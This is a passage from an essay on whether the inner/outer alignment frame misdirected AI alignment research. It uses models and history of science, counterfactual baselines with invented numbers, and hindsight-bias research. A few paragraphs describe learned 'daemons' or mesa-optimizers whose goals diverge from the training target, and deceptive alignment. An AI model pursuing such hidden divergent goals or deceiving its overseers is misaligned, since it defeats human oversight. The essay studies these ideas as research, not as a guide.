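As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are 20 chemists, with k = 0.2, p₁ = 0.6 for X-rays and p₂ = 0.3 for model-building. If all 20 use X-rays, the community succeeds with probability 0.589. The formula puts the best number of chemists on X-rays at 11.7. With 12 on X-rays and 8 building models, the probability rises to 0.785, even though everyone considers model-building the worse method. With only three chemists, all three should use X-rays, so a very small field may do best by concentrating on one method.

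Kitcher's remedy relies on scientists' vanity. If the chemists want a prize, and everyone using the winning method is equally likely to get it, the first of the 20 to leave X-rays raises their own chance of winning from about 2.9% to 5.4%. Others follow until 15 are left on X-rays, which brings the community's chance of success to 0.760, close to the best possible.

This fails if a method produces nothing until a critical mass of people work on it. The first person to switch to it then gains nothing, and a large community can stay stuck with everyone on one method. Kitcher thinks laboratory heads can help because they can move a whole team at once. If research on how training forms values needs a critical mass, then Turner and Pope were in roughly the position of the first people to switch.

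The model shows that a field can neglect an alternative without anyone making a mistake. But it assumes that scientists know each method's chance of success, an idealization that Kitcher acknowledges. Alignment researchers disagree about those chances, so nobody can use the formula to calculate how many of them should have worked on something else.

### Bad news travels too fast

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) studied communities whose members learn as they go, unlike Kitcher's chemists. In his introductory example, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment they understand well and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses whichever treatment seems more likely to be better, and only trials of the new treatment provide information about it.

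Suppose the new treatment really is better, but researchers C and D, who try it, both get slightly discouraging results. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. All four then share what they know:

| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better, before | Treatment tried | Belief after hearing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | old | 0.18 |
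| B | 0.49 | old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | new | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | new | 0.46 |

D's belief of 0.66 means odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or about 1.94 to 1. Each discouraging result multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so two results lower them to about 0.86 to 1, a probability of 0.46. All four researchers now favour the old treatment, so nobody tries the new one again and no further evidence can correct the error. If the new treatment is better, the chance of two discouraging results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

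If D had known only her own result, her belief would have fallen to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial, which might have corrected the error. Because the others had shared their results with her, she ran no more trials, and the group abandoned the better treatment.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups in which researchers sat in a circle and saw only their neighbours' results reached the truth more often than groups in which everyone saw everyone's results. But they took much longer, because helpful results also spread slowly.

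Zollman reported that this ranking survived changes to the treatments' success rates. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations over a much wider range of settings and found that the advantage of limited communication often vanished. Zollman had set the success rates at 0.5 and 0.501, which are very hard to tell apart. Limited communication helped only when the difference was small, there were few researchers and each round had few trials. In easier conditions it only slowed everyone down. Rosenstock and colleagues think such models show what could happen in a real community, and deserve most attention when the result is robust or there is good reason to believe the model's conditions hold.

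Alignment research around 2019 met some of those conditions. The field was small, its members read each other's work on the same forums, and it was hard to tell which approach was doing better. But the researchers in Zollman's model abandon the better option because they tested it and got unlucky results, whereas much of the dispute over the inner-outer frame is about ideas that, according to the critics, hardly anyone tested.

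Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that the mechanisms that protect minority views by keeping scientists working on different ideas can also stop them from agreeing promptly on a successful theory. In a handbook review of the whole literature, Zollman (2025) calls the relationship between networks and belief "quite complex" and finds only a few general lessons.

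### The case for sharing a framework

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn thought that concentration made mature science possible. His best example is electricity, which he discusses in *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In the early eighteenth century, there were almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. With no common starting point, researchers kept going back over the fundamentals and studied whichever effects suited their own theory.

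One group of researchers thought of electricity as a fluid. They had trouble explaining many attractions and repulsions, but their belief led several of them to try to bottle the fluid, which produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the main reason the field accepted his theory, even though he could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

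Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's remark that "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." Once researchers studying electricity agreed on the basics, they could build special equipment for narrow questions. People who had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances had found no simple pattern. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb found one because he built an apparatus to measure the force between point charges. He chose to measure that force because the accepted theory held that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance.

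A long run of failure need not count against a framework either. In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, another chapter, Kuhn describes how eighteenth-century scientists repeatedly failed to derive the moon's motion from Newton's laws. Some suggested changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 one of them solved the problem by working out how to apply the existing law. Turner treats the years of failure to write a safe objective as a sign that the search is misguided, but a critic could have made a similar argument against Newton's law before the moon problem was solved.

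Kuhn also described the drawbacks of sharing a framework. Scientists who share one mostly choose problems that they can assume have solutions, and they may neglect important problems that they can't state in its terms. He thought these restrictions relax when the framework stops working. But scientists have to notice that it has stopped working, which is difficult if it has given them a puzzle with no solution. Kuhn's example is a jigsaw made of random pieces from two different boxes. If Turner is right that no objective can withstand a superintelligent optimizer, then outer alignment in its most literal sense also has no solution, and years of concentrated work on it would not succeed the way work on the moon did. It may still be possible to meet Christiano's weaker standard for a reward.

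Widespread use of one frame among alignment researchers is therefore not in itself evidence of harm. A more informative question is whether they produced results that people could still use after giving up the frame, as physicists still use Coulomb's law. Alignment researchers may also have gained less from sharing a frame than the electricians did, because the definition of inner alignment kept changing.

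### Which mechanism fits which charge

Of the five kinds of charge against the frame, these mechanisms best explain the charge that it blocked alternatives, but each implies a different history. If fixation was responsible, researchers believed they had looked for alternatives but had hardly considered them. If Zollman's model applies, someone tried the alternative, got poor early results and told everyone. If the cause was a missing critical mass, some researchers knew about the alternative and even thought it promising, but saw no point in pursuing it alone. Pope's claim that researchers walled off a whole space of solutions sounds most like fixation.

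Kitcher's model is the natural explanation for diverted effort. It does not require researchers to be confused, so showing that they understood the frame well would not answer this charge. In Kuhn's account, effort is diverted because a framework supplies problems that look solvable, and people work on those.

Luchins's volunteers declared a problem impossible when one subtraction would have solved it, which shows how beliefs about difficulty can become distorted. Their mistake fits the complaint that the frame made alignment look harder than it is, but not Turner's warning that the frame can also encourage optimism.

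Unfair dismissal fits Kuhn's observation that scientists reject problems outside their framework as somebody else's business or not worth the time. Fixation could contribute if reviewers trained in the frame look only at the features of a proposal they learned to check. The influence of eminent people could also contribute. Economists have studied this influence by examining what happens to a field after a leading scientist dies.

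These mechanisms explain the charge of confusion least well. The chess players knew what a checkmate was, and the chemists in Kitcher's story agreed about everything. Fixation might explain why a researcher who can derive the reinforcement learning equations still slips into thinking that the model wants reward, but it doesn't explain where that thought came from. Turner attributes it to misleading words like "reward," which is a more plausible explanation than anything in the experiments or the models.

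## Misdirected compared with what?

Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* predicts that the field would gain a great deal if researchers gave up some of their outer-inner thinking in most situations. Turner is comparing a future in which researchers keep the frame with one in which they work with loss as chisel and Hubinger's training stories instead. Anyone who says the frame misdirected the field is comparing two pasts, and the critics are much less specific about those. For example, Turner estimates that people spent tens of thousands of researcher-hours on a mistake, but the estimate leaves out what they would otherwise have done, which could have been worse.

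### Harm as a difference

A claim of harm is complete only when it names the history that the critic has in mind. The harm is then

harm = V(alternative) − V(actual)

V(actual) is the useful progress the field had made by a given date. V(alternative) is the progress it would have made by the same date in the other history, the counterfactual baseline. If V(alternative) − V(actual) is positive, the frame misdirected the field, and if it is negative, the frame helped. A frame can therefore contain serious errors and still have done no harm, if researchers would have done worse without it.

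We can't judge usefulness only by the frame's own standards, because a method for detecting mesa-optimizers is a much larger advance to someone who expects networks to contain them than to someone who doesn't. Kinzel's *State of the field*, a survey of the debate over whether science could have turned out differently, similarly notes that there may be no neutral way to compare rival approaches that pursue different goals. A reasonable compromise is to count results that both sides could use, such as general interpretability tools or the finding that a few randomly placed coins greatly improve the CoinRun agent.

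There are at least four baselines a critic or defender might choose:

- **No shared frame.** After 2019, researchers carry on with a mixture of vocabularies, somewhat like Kuhn's electricians before Franklin.
- **The frame most likely to have arisen instead.** Some other way of dividing the problem catches on, for better or worse, given what people were already discussing.
- **The same idea under another name.** The labels and perhaps the authors are different, but researchers work on the same two problems.
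- **The best frame then conceivable.** The field adopts the most productive way of thinking that anyone could have worked out from what people knew in 2019.

### An invented example

Suppose that researchers spent 40 researcher-years working under the frame and that each year yielded 0.2 units of useful progress. V(actual) is then 8 units. All the numbers here are made up, including the yields for the alternatives:

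| Baseline | Yield per researcher-year | Progress from 40 researcher-years | Harm done by the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best frame then conceivable | 0.5 | 20 | 12 |
| Frame most likely to have arisen instead | 0.25 | 10 | 2 |
| Same idea under another name | 0.2 | 8 | 0 |
| No shared frame | 0.1 | 4 | −4 |

A critic and a defender could agree on every number in this table and still disagree about whether the frame did harm. Pope's complaint that researchers closed off a whole space of solutions is closest to the first row. The critical reviewer nominated the 2019 paper anyway because people had said so little publicly about the problem before, and that reason is closer to the last row.

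If the question is what the frame did to the field, the natural comparison is with what would probably have happened if researchers had not adopted it. Comparing it with the best conceivable frame is too strict a test on its own. Almost any frame in any science would fail, since somebody could nearly always have thought of something better, and failing would show a missed opportunity more than misdirection. Comparing it with having no frame is too lenient on its own, because even a poor shared vocabulary saves people from explaining themselves from scratch.

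The table also assumes that every history has the same 40 researcher-years. But a frame that is easy to teach may bring more people into a field, which matters because V is a total. If the most likely alternative had been harder to explain and had attracted only 30 researcher-years, it would have produced 7.5 units at 0.25 per researcher-year. The actual frame would then be half a unit ahead, despite its lower yield per researcher-year.

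### Daemons, doors and gaps

There is fairly good evidence that part of the inner-outer frame was overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to bring it about. That part would probably have developed even without the 2019 paper.

The idea of an optimizer that produces another optimizer was already circulating. LessWrong's *Mesa optimization* traces a similar idea to a 2003 message by Wei Dai on SL4, an early mailing list about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, later wrote an article about it on the explanatory website Arbital, "probably in 2016" according to LessWrong's *Optimization daemons*. *Optimization daemons* also lists two posts on the subject that Jessica Taylor wrote while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

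Arbital's *Optimization daemons* contains much of what the 2019 paper would say about mesa-optimizers. Strong optimization pressure on a system can turn that system into an optimizer, as natural selection did with human brains. The new optimizer, or daemon, has goals that at first fit the original target but later diverge from it. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that heavily optimizes one of its own internal systems and is suddenly taken over by a daemon whose goal is to maximize something once correlated with available computer memory. He wants at least one of four conditions to hold wherever anyone applies such pressure. The pressure could be too weak to create daemons, or the system under pressure could be too limited to contain one. (He thought a three-layer network without loops and with fewer than a trillion neurons was probably safe.) The AI could also understand the problem well enough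 to avoid making daemons, or could create only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties.

By July 2018 researchers were linking to a post called *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* A minimal circuit is the smallest one that can do a given job, so the question was whether a daemon could exist in a system with no unnecessary parts. By October 2019 there was another post called *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* The vocabulary had changed but the question was almost the same, which is roughly what the third baseline describes.

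Machine learning researchers were already familiar with a related problem, distributional shift, which is a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it is later used on. Hubinger and colleagues use the term without explaining it, and one of their examples fits it. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, and might then look for red objects when the doors are blue. A researcher with no theory of mesa-optimizers could have described this as a model that relied on colour, and would have tried training it with doors of several colours.

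Hubinger and colleagues also credit Jan Leike and others with the "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward a system trains on and the reward an observer would infer from its behaviour, given a perfect method for inferring it. They describe their own inner problem as one kind of reward-result gap, so researchers could plausibly have adopted the gap as their frame instead. Researchers would still have asked why a trained system pursues something other than its reward, but they would have defined the problem by behaviour, as Langosco and colleagues later did. They might have avoided years of confusion over what counts as a mesa-optimizer. They might also have paid less attention to deceptive alignment, which behaviour in training does not reveal.

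These precursors support different conclusions. *Other Histories, Other Sciences*, a review of a collection on the contingency of science, points out that many different things in a science can be contingent, to degrees that change over time. The worry about learned optimizers had several advocates before 2019 and would very probably have continued without the paper. There is much less evidence that someone else would soon have paired that worry with a second problem called outer alignment. Arbital's article does not make this pairing, and three of its four conditions are ways of not getting daemons at all. Turner objects mainly to the pairing, because it suggests a plan with two steps.

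### What multiple discoveries show

The general case for inevitability rests on how often scientists make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton called these discoveries "multiples" and proposed in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of Merton's examples is Henry Cavendish's unpublished work. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again.

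Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, was more careful about what multiples imply. They suggest that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. But historians usually know only about the people who succeeded, not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. With too few, Merton wrote, a discovery may be "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". This caution applies especially to alignment research in 2019, when the field was small.

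He also argued against the inference that all but one of the discoverers were superfluous, because many findings go unnoticed until another person repeats them. Several people had thought of learned optimizers before 2019, but the paper may still have made a larger group take notice.

If the paper mostly introduced early a frame that would have arrived anyway, its effect is limited to the period before a substitute would have appeared. In the invented example, suppose a substitute would have appeared after the first 10 researcher-years, and researchers would have worked without any shared frame until then. Without the paper, the field would have produced 10 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.2 = 7 units, so the paper gained it 1 unit instead of 4. The same reasoning limits the harm. If researchers would have spent those 10 researcher-years on the best conceivable approach before the substitute drew them away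 from it, the field would have produced 10 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.2 = 11 units, and the harm is 3 units instead of 12.

Someone who doesn't know which alternative would have happened can weight each one by its probability. If the chances are 60% for the same idea under another name, 25% for a different frame, 10% for no shared frame and 5% for the best frame, the expected harm is 0.6 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.1 × (−4) + 0.05 × 12 = 0.7 units. These weights are invented, as are the yields, but they show how the expected harm can be far smaller than the 12 units measured against the best frame when that frame was unlikely.

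If others would have proposed the same frame anyway, that is a much better defence of the 2019 paper than of the frame. Merton noted in passing that scientists have sometimes arrived independently at errors. If three groups would each have led alignment researchers in the same unproductive direction, no single group made much difference, but the direction was still unproductive. How much credit or blame the paper deserves therefore depends partly on whether the same idea would have appeared under another name. Judging whether researchers were right to divide the problem this way requires a comparison with a history in which no one did.

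Counting more multiples does not settle how much of science is inevitable. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examined 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020. Each had at least 100 citations and, judging by later citations, had displaced the earlier work it relied on most. Papers that displaced the same earlier work were treated as multiples. Merton's model assumes that discoveries arrive independently, so it predicts that the number of papers in each group follows a Poisson distribution. The actual distribution had a long tail, with a few earlier works displaced by far more papers than chance would suggest. Three other collections of multiples showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, as Merton argued, but that his mathematics was wrong.

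Their measure is rather indirect, though. A paper and the work it displaced shared a field label with probability 0.62, against 0.015 by chance, which shows that they were on related topics but not that two successors found the same thing. In one of their examples, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both reworked Kurt Gödel's results within about a year of each other, Church with a formal calculus and Turing with an imaginary machine. Li and colleagues write that Church's framework could have become the dominant one and science would still have advanced. So even if breakthroughs are inevitable, the framework around them can depend on who makes them first.

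### Biology without Darwin

Historians and philosophers have argued for decades about how seriously to take such alternatives. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the dispute its usual form around 1999. He asked whether, if some scientific results are correct, any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would have to contain or imply the same results. Inevitabilists say yes, while contingentists think a different science could have been just as successful, such as a flourishing high-energy physics without quarks. Kinzel reports that Hacking placed himself at 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly inevitabilist) to 5 (strongly contingentist).

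Critics of the inner/outer frame think the alternative would have been better, which is a bolder claim than that of Hacking's contingentist, who holds only that it would have been as good. But unlike the contingentist, they don't have to show that the two histories would never converge, because the frame would still have done harm if research took longer to reach the same place.

Peter Bowler's 2013 book *Darwin Deleted* is the best-known worked example of a counterfactual history of science. Bowler imagines that Charles Darwin never published *On the Origin of Species*, and argues that late nineteenth-century biologists would have favoured theories in which evolution progresses towards a goal. He thinks biology would still have been recognizable. *Experimenting with the scientific past* (Radick 2016) summarizes an earlier essay of Bowler's as arguing that biologists would eventually have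 accepted roughly the same elements in a different order, and that the order would have affected which ideas they treated as central and which as marginal.

This is a useful model for the inner-outer case, where the idea that critics say researchers missed was in print by 2020, in the passage by Richard Ngo that Turner quotes. If the frame did harm here, it did so by limiting how much researchers discussed that idea. Radick describes something similar in chemistry. Eighteenth-century chemists took for granted that water boils over a range of temperatures, depending on the vessel and the water, while their successors treat the boiling point as constant. He suspects that chemists always remembered the variation but stopped giving it much attention.

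Radick's main defence of counterfactual history is that historians can't avoid it. To say that one thing mattered to another is to say that without the first, the second would have gone differently. His best example is the historian Richard Evans, who dismissed counterfactual history in a 2014 book as mostly wish-fulfilling fantasy. In earlier work on Nazi Germany, Evans had written that without the language of social Darwinism, Nazi ideology "would not have been able to develop as it did". The same reply applies to anyone who says the frame's influence can't be discussed. A defender who credits the 2019 paper with drawing people to interpretability is also claiming that fewer people would have taken it up without the paper.

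Radick's own case is the dispute over Gregor Mendel's theory of inheritance. After three botanists revived Mendel's work in 1900, the Oxford biologist W. F. R. Weldon argued that it ignored too much. He used a colour plate to show that real peas come in every shade from yellow to green, rather than in two distinct colours. He thought a trait depends on ancestry and surroundings as well as on what an organism inherits from its parents, and he was writing a book on this theory when he died in 1906. Radick asks whether biology might have been less inclined to treat genes as destiny if Weldon had lived to finish the book.

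### How would anyone check?

The usual objection is that such questions have no checkable answers. In the version Hacking called "put up or shut up", the possibility of a successful alternative science is idle speculation until the contingentist can point to one. The contingentist can answer that this demand is impossible to meet, because building a science takes a whole community and decades of funding. Kinzel thinks this reply makes the contingentist's claim harder to support. Evidence from the real world bears on an imagined one only if the two are very similar, and a history in which whole communities worked on something else is no longer similar enough.

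Steven French restated the objection as a dilemma. If an abandoned theory was only a sketch, nobody can tell whether it would have succeeded. If scientists had worked it out in detail, they presumably had good reasons for dropping it. This dilemma is a problem for anyone who thinks alignment researchers should have started from the chisel view in 2019, when it was at best a sketch. But it leaves out alternatives that researchers took up later. Turner and Pope developed their alternative, including an account of human values called shard theory, and how that work fares is evidence about what an earlier start could have achieved.

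Inevitabilists have a similar problem. They may say that any serious investigation of light would have found its speed, about 186,000 miles per second. But Ole Rømer investigated it seriously in the seventeenth century and got about 140,000. The inevitabilist can add that Rømer would have got the right answer with modern instruments and no mistakes, but then the claim is nearly empty. The claim that any competent researchers would have ended up with the inner-outer frame also becomes nearly empty if "competent" comes to mean sharing the 2019 paper's way of thinking.

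Agreement between independent lines of research would be better evidence. Radick has proposed it as a test, in which a conclusion looks more inevitable the more separate paths lead to it. But he found that the three botanists of 1900 shared influences and had all come across Mendel earlier in their research, as Kinzel recounts. Alignment's precursors were even less independent. Hubinger and colleagues cite the Arbital article and thank Leike and Paul Christiano for their help. The precursors are closer to a single conversation than to several discoveries of one idea. That conversation would probably have continued without the paper, but this is weak evidence about whether outsiders would have reached the same view.

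Kinzel doubts that historical evidence can settle the general dispute, since each side can explain away the other's cases. But a claim about one frame over a few years doesn't depend on settling that dispute.

### Small changes, short horizons, living advocates

A counterfactual is constrained enough to use if it changes little. Weldon gave his students the example of Lord Rayleigh, whose measurements of the weight of nitrogen disagreed slightly. Rayleigh refused to average the difference away, which led him and William Ramsay to discover argon. Supposing that he had taken the average changes a single decision by one person. A comparable change in alignment would be for the 2019 paper to appear with its full analysis of learned optimizers but without presenting inner and outer alignment as a pair. Removing every trace of the worry about learned optimizers would mean rewriting at least sixteen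 years of discussion, and almost anything could follow from a change that large.

The horizon should also be short. We can reasonably ask what alignment researchers would have worked on by the end of 2022, since most of them were already in the field and their interests are on record. Each further year adds new researchers, models and reasons to change direction, all of which would also have been different. This makes Radick's question about biology a century after Weldon's death much harder, and he looked for evidence in a classroom experiment as well as in archives.

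Finally, the alternative should have had advocates at the time. *The value of counterfactual analysis*, an essay in Technology's Stories, discusses a historian's study of the Boomer/Post bridge, a proposed river crossing at St. Louis that lost to the Eads Bridge. The losing design had some technical advantages and better-connected backers. A historian can study its plans and supporters, which is impossible for a bridge nobody proposed. Among alignment's alternatives, the reward-result gap passes this test easily. The chisel view does not clearly pass for 2019, because Ngo's passage dates from 2020 and Turner's essay from 2022.

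Of the four baselines, the frame most likely to have arisen instead can meet all these conditions if the critic names it and says who was already using it. The same idea under another name also meets them. The baseline with no shared frame is harder to judge, although the years just before 2019 give some idea of how the field worked without the inner/outer frame.

The best frame conceivable at the time is the hardest comparison to define, because "conceivable" has no obvious limit. *The normative turn*, an essay on counterfactuals in the history of science, compares this kind of reasoning to a time traveller who tries to persuade people in the past as well as understand them. That suggests a usable limit. A time traveller who wanted researchers in 2019 to adopt the chisel view could show them the update equation for reinforcement learning, which they already had, and argue from how animals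 learn, but could not cite results from models that nobody had yet trained.

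## How much of the verdict is hindsight?

People who judge the inner-outer frame today have evidence that alignment researchers lacked in 2019, including results from language models far more capable than any that existed then. Some of that evidence helps them judge the frame correctly. But psychologists have found that people who know how something turned out tend to overrate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias. People also tend to rate the same decision as worse when it happened to end badly.

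### Four endings to one war

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2003) describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. The Gurkas were few but fought bravely on ground that suited them, and the British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. The students then gave a probability to each of four outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a final sentence that stated one of the outcomes as fact, so three of those groups read something false. These are the average probabilities from one set of 100 students:

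| Outcome the students read | British victory | Gurka victory | Stalemate, no peace settlement | Stalemate with a peace settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 21.3% | 32.3% | 12.3% |
| British victory (true) | 57.2% | 14.3% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| Gurka victory | 30.3% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 25.7% | 17.0% | 48.0% | 9.9% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 33.0% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 27.0% |

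In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, which covered four events, the group that had read about an outcome thought it was more likely than the uninformed group did. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds people gave the outcome.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. In a second group of students, those who read no ending rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 4.28 out of 7. Those who read that the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who read that the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11.

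It can be right to revise a probability upwards after the event. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. If the first four draws give two of each and the fifth is blue, it is right to think that blue was somewhat more likely than 50%. It is a mistake to believe that one would have said so before the fifth draw.

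Fischhoff's other two experiments tested for that mistake. In one, he gave 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated it 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who hadn't known it. In the other, he asked 94 students to guess how other students, who didn't know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't. Judging what researchers should have seen in 2019 is very similar to this last task.

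The false endings had this effect as well as the true ones. So critics who believe the frame failed and defenders who believe it succeeded are both open to hindsight bias, whether or not they are right.

### Remembering one's own forecasts

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also studied how people remember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later, without warning, they asked the students to recall their estimates. After two weeks, 67% of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% did. The bias was weaker for events they believed had not happened, for which only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities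 than they had.

The errors could be large. For events that students thought had happened, a line fitted to the typical answers was

remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability

with both in percent. A student who had given such an event a 10% chance would therefore typically remember having said about 58%. If alignment researchers' memories work in the same way, someone who recalls having doubted the frame in 2019 is offering weak evidence, and a dated post or forecast is worth much more.

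People's motives can distort their judgement in either direction. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review, suggests that people who controlled something that went wrong tend to say nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. If so, the frame's inventors would tend to underestimate how visible its faults were, and later researchers would tend to overestimate it. Hubinger's public admission that the terminology was a mistake goes against the tendency expected of inventors.

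### How much to discount

The average effect of hindsight bias is moderate. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier analysis of 122 studies, called the effect small, but its correlation of 0.17 is about 0.35 standard deviations, which is close to the 2004 figure. The 2004 analysis also found a smaller effect for real events and case histories than for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities.

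Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful one from 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures from 2024 and 2025. A companion entry, FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, covers a 1977 study by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff of people's tendency to call a study's results predictable once they know them. It lists one successful replication, with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40. The 1977 study is closer to the dispute over the frame because the critics are also judging research.

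Fischhoff's figures give a rough idea of how much hindsight may inflate a confident verdict. Suppose a critic says today that researchers in 2019 had an even chance of seeing the frame's flaw. If hindsight has doubled the odds, the undistorted chance is about one in three. The ratios in Fischhoff's data ran from 1.2 to 3.5, which would put the chance between 22% and 45%. This is only an illustration, because students judging a forgotten war are a poor guide to experts judging their own field. A distortion of this size would make a modest chance look fairly good, but it would not by itself make a well-hidden flaw look obvious.

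Hindsight also affects estimates of harm. In the invented example with an expected harm of 0.7 units, the best conceivable frame had a 5% chance of catching on. Someone who knows that researchers later proposed a promising alternative may overrate the chance that they would have done so earlier. Doubling the best frame's odds of catching on raises its chance to about 10% and the expected harm to about 1.2 units, if the other three histories keep the same proportions to one another. Hindsight can also make the estimate too low. Because everyone knows that the inner-outer frame caught on, its rise may look more inevitable than it was, and the 2019 paper less influential.

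### Thinking of other endings

Fischhoff's second experiment showed that telling people to ignore what they know doesn't help much. Roese and Vohs recommend having people explain how a different outcome could have come about. In one study they describe, physicians learned a patient's symptoms and then the correct diagnosis. Some also had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been right, which reduced their hindsight bias but did not remove it.

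Roese and Vohs call the method consistently effective. That is hard to reconcile with Guilbault and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not show smaller effects than other studies. The meta-analysis grouped all such attempts together, so ineffective methods may have hidden an effective one, but the result is still a reason not to expect too much from this method.

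The method can also backfire. When people struggle to think of a tenth reason why things could have gone differently, they take the difficulty as a sign that the outcome was inevitable, so Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three. They add that a "what if" story can make the bias worse if it supplies one neat cause. Someone who thinks "if she had trained harder, she would have won" finds the defeat more inevitable than before, because her lack of training now explains it. "If researchers had not adopted the frame, they would have studied how training forms values" is the same kind of story.

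To use the method properly, a critic would write down two or three ways in which that other history could have gone badly. For example, the models available in 2019 might have been too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their values, or researchers might have neglected deceptive alignment. A defender could do the same for the actual history, and ask how a field with this frame could have done worse than it did.

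### A good decision with a bad result

Hindsight bias concerns how likely something seemed. People can also judge a decision by its result even when they know the exact odds, which psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The physician chose to operate. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

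The students rated seven pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome. They rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of comparisons, the failure higher in 9.3%, and the two equally in the rest. Twenty students is a very small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and found a larger effect. It appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

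A decision's outcome is sometimes fair evidence of how well it was made. Baron and Hershey point out that if we don't know what a decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision was careless. This reason for using outcomes is weaker for the inner-outer frame than for most decisions, because its inventors published their reasoning at length, including their doubts.

The operation also shows why three questions about the frame need separate answers. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to men who survive the surgery, the operation adds 0.92 × 15 − 10 = 3.8 years to the patient's life expectancy. The man who died during surgery lost about ten years. In his case, the physician's estimate of the risk was right and the decision to operate was reasonable, but the decision did great harm.

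Whether the frame divides the problem badly depends on facts about AI systems and how to align them, so later evidence is the best evidence, and there is no reason to discount it. Roese and Vohs argue more generally that knowledge gained afterwards helps people decide what to do next, and misleads only when they use it to judge someone who lacked it.

Whether researchers were unreasonable to adopt the frame depends on what they knew or could easily have found out at the time, so an experiment from 2024 isn't directly relevant.

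Whether adopting the inner versus outer alignment frame did harm depends on what researchers did afterwards and on what they would have done without it. Later evidence is essential for establishing what they did. Hindsight bias affects judgments about what they would have done, because nobody observed that alternative history and people have to estimate how likely it was.

Any combination of answers is possible. Researchers could have had good reasons to adopt a mistaken frame that set the field back. They could also have adopted one for poor reasons and lost nothing, because the likely alternative was no better. The word "misdirected" tends to blur these differences because it sounds like a criticism of the people who directed the research, but it describes only the harm.

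### Worth pursuing, whether or not it is true

Philosophers of science have a standard for judging whether a new idea is worth working on before anyone knows whether it is right. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means spending time on it to see where it leads. Scientists can reasonably pursue a theory they think is probably false. Laudan thought it was rational to pursue one that was solving problems faster than its rivals, even if the rivals had solved more problems overall.

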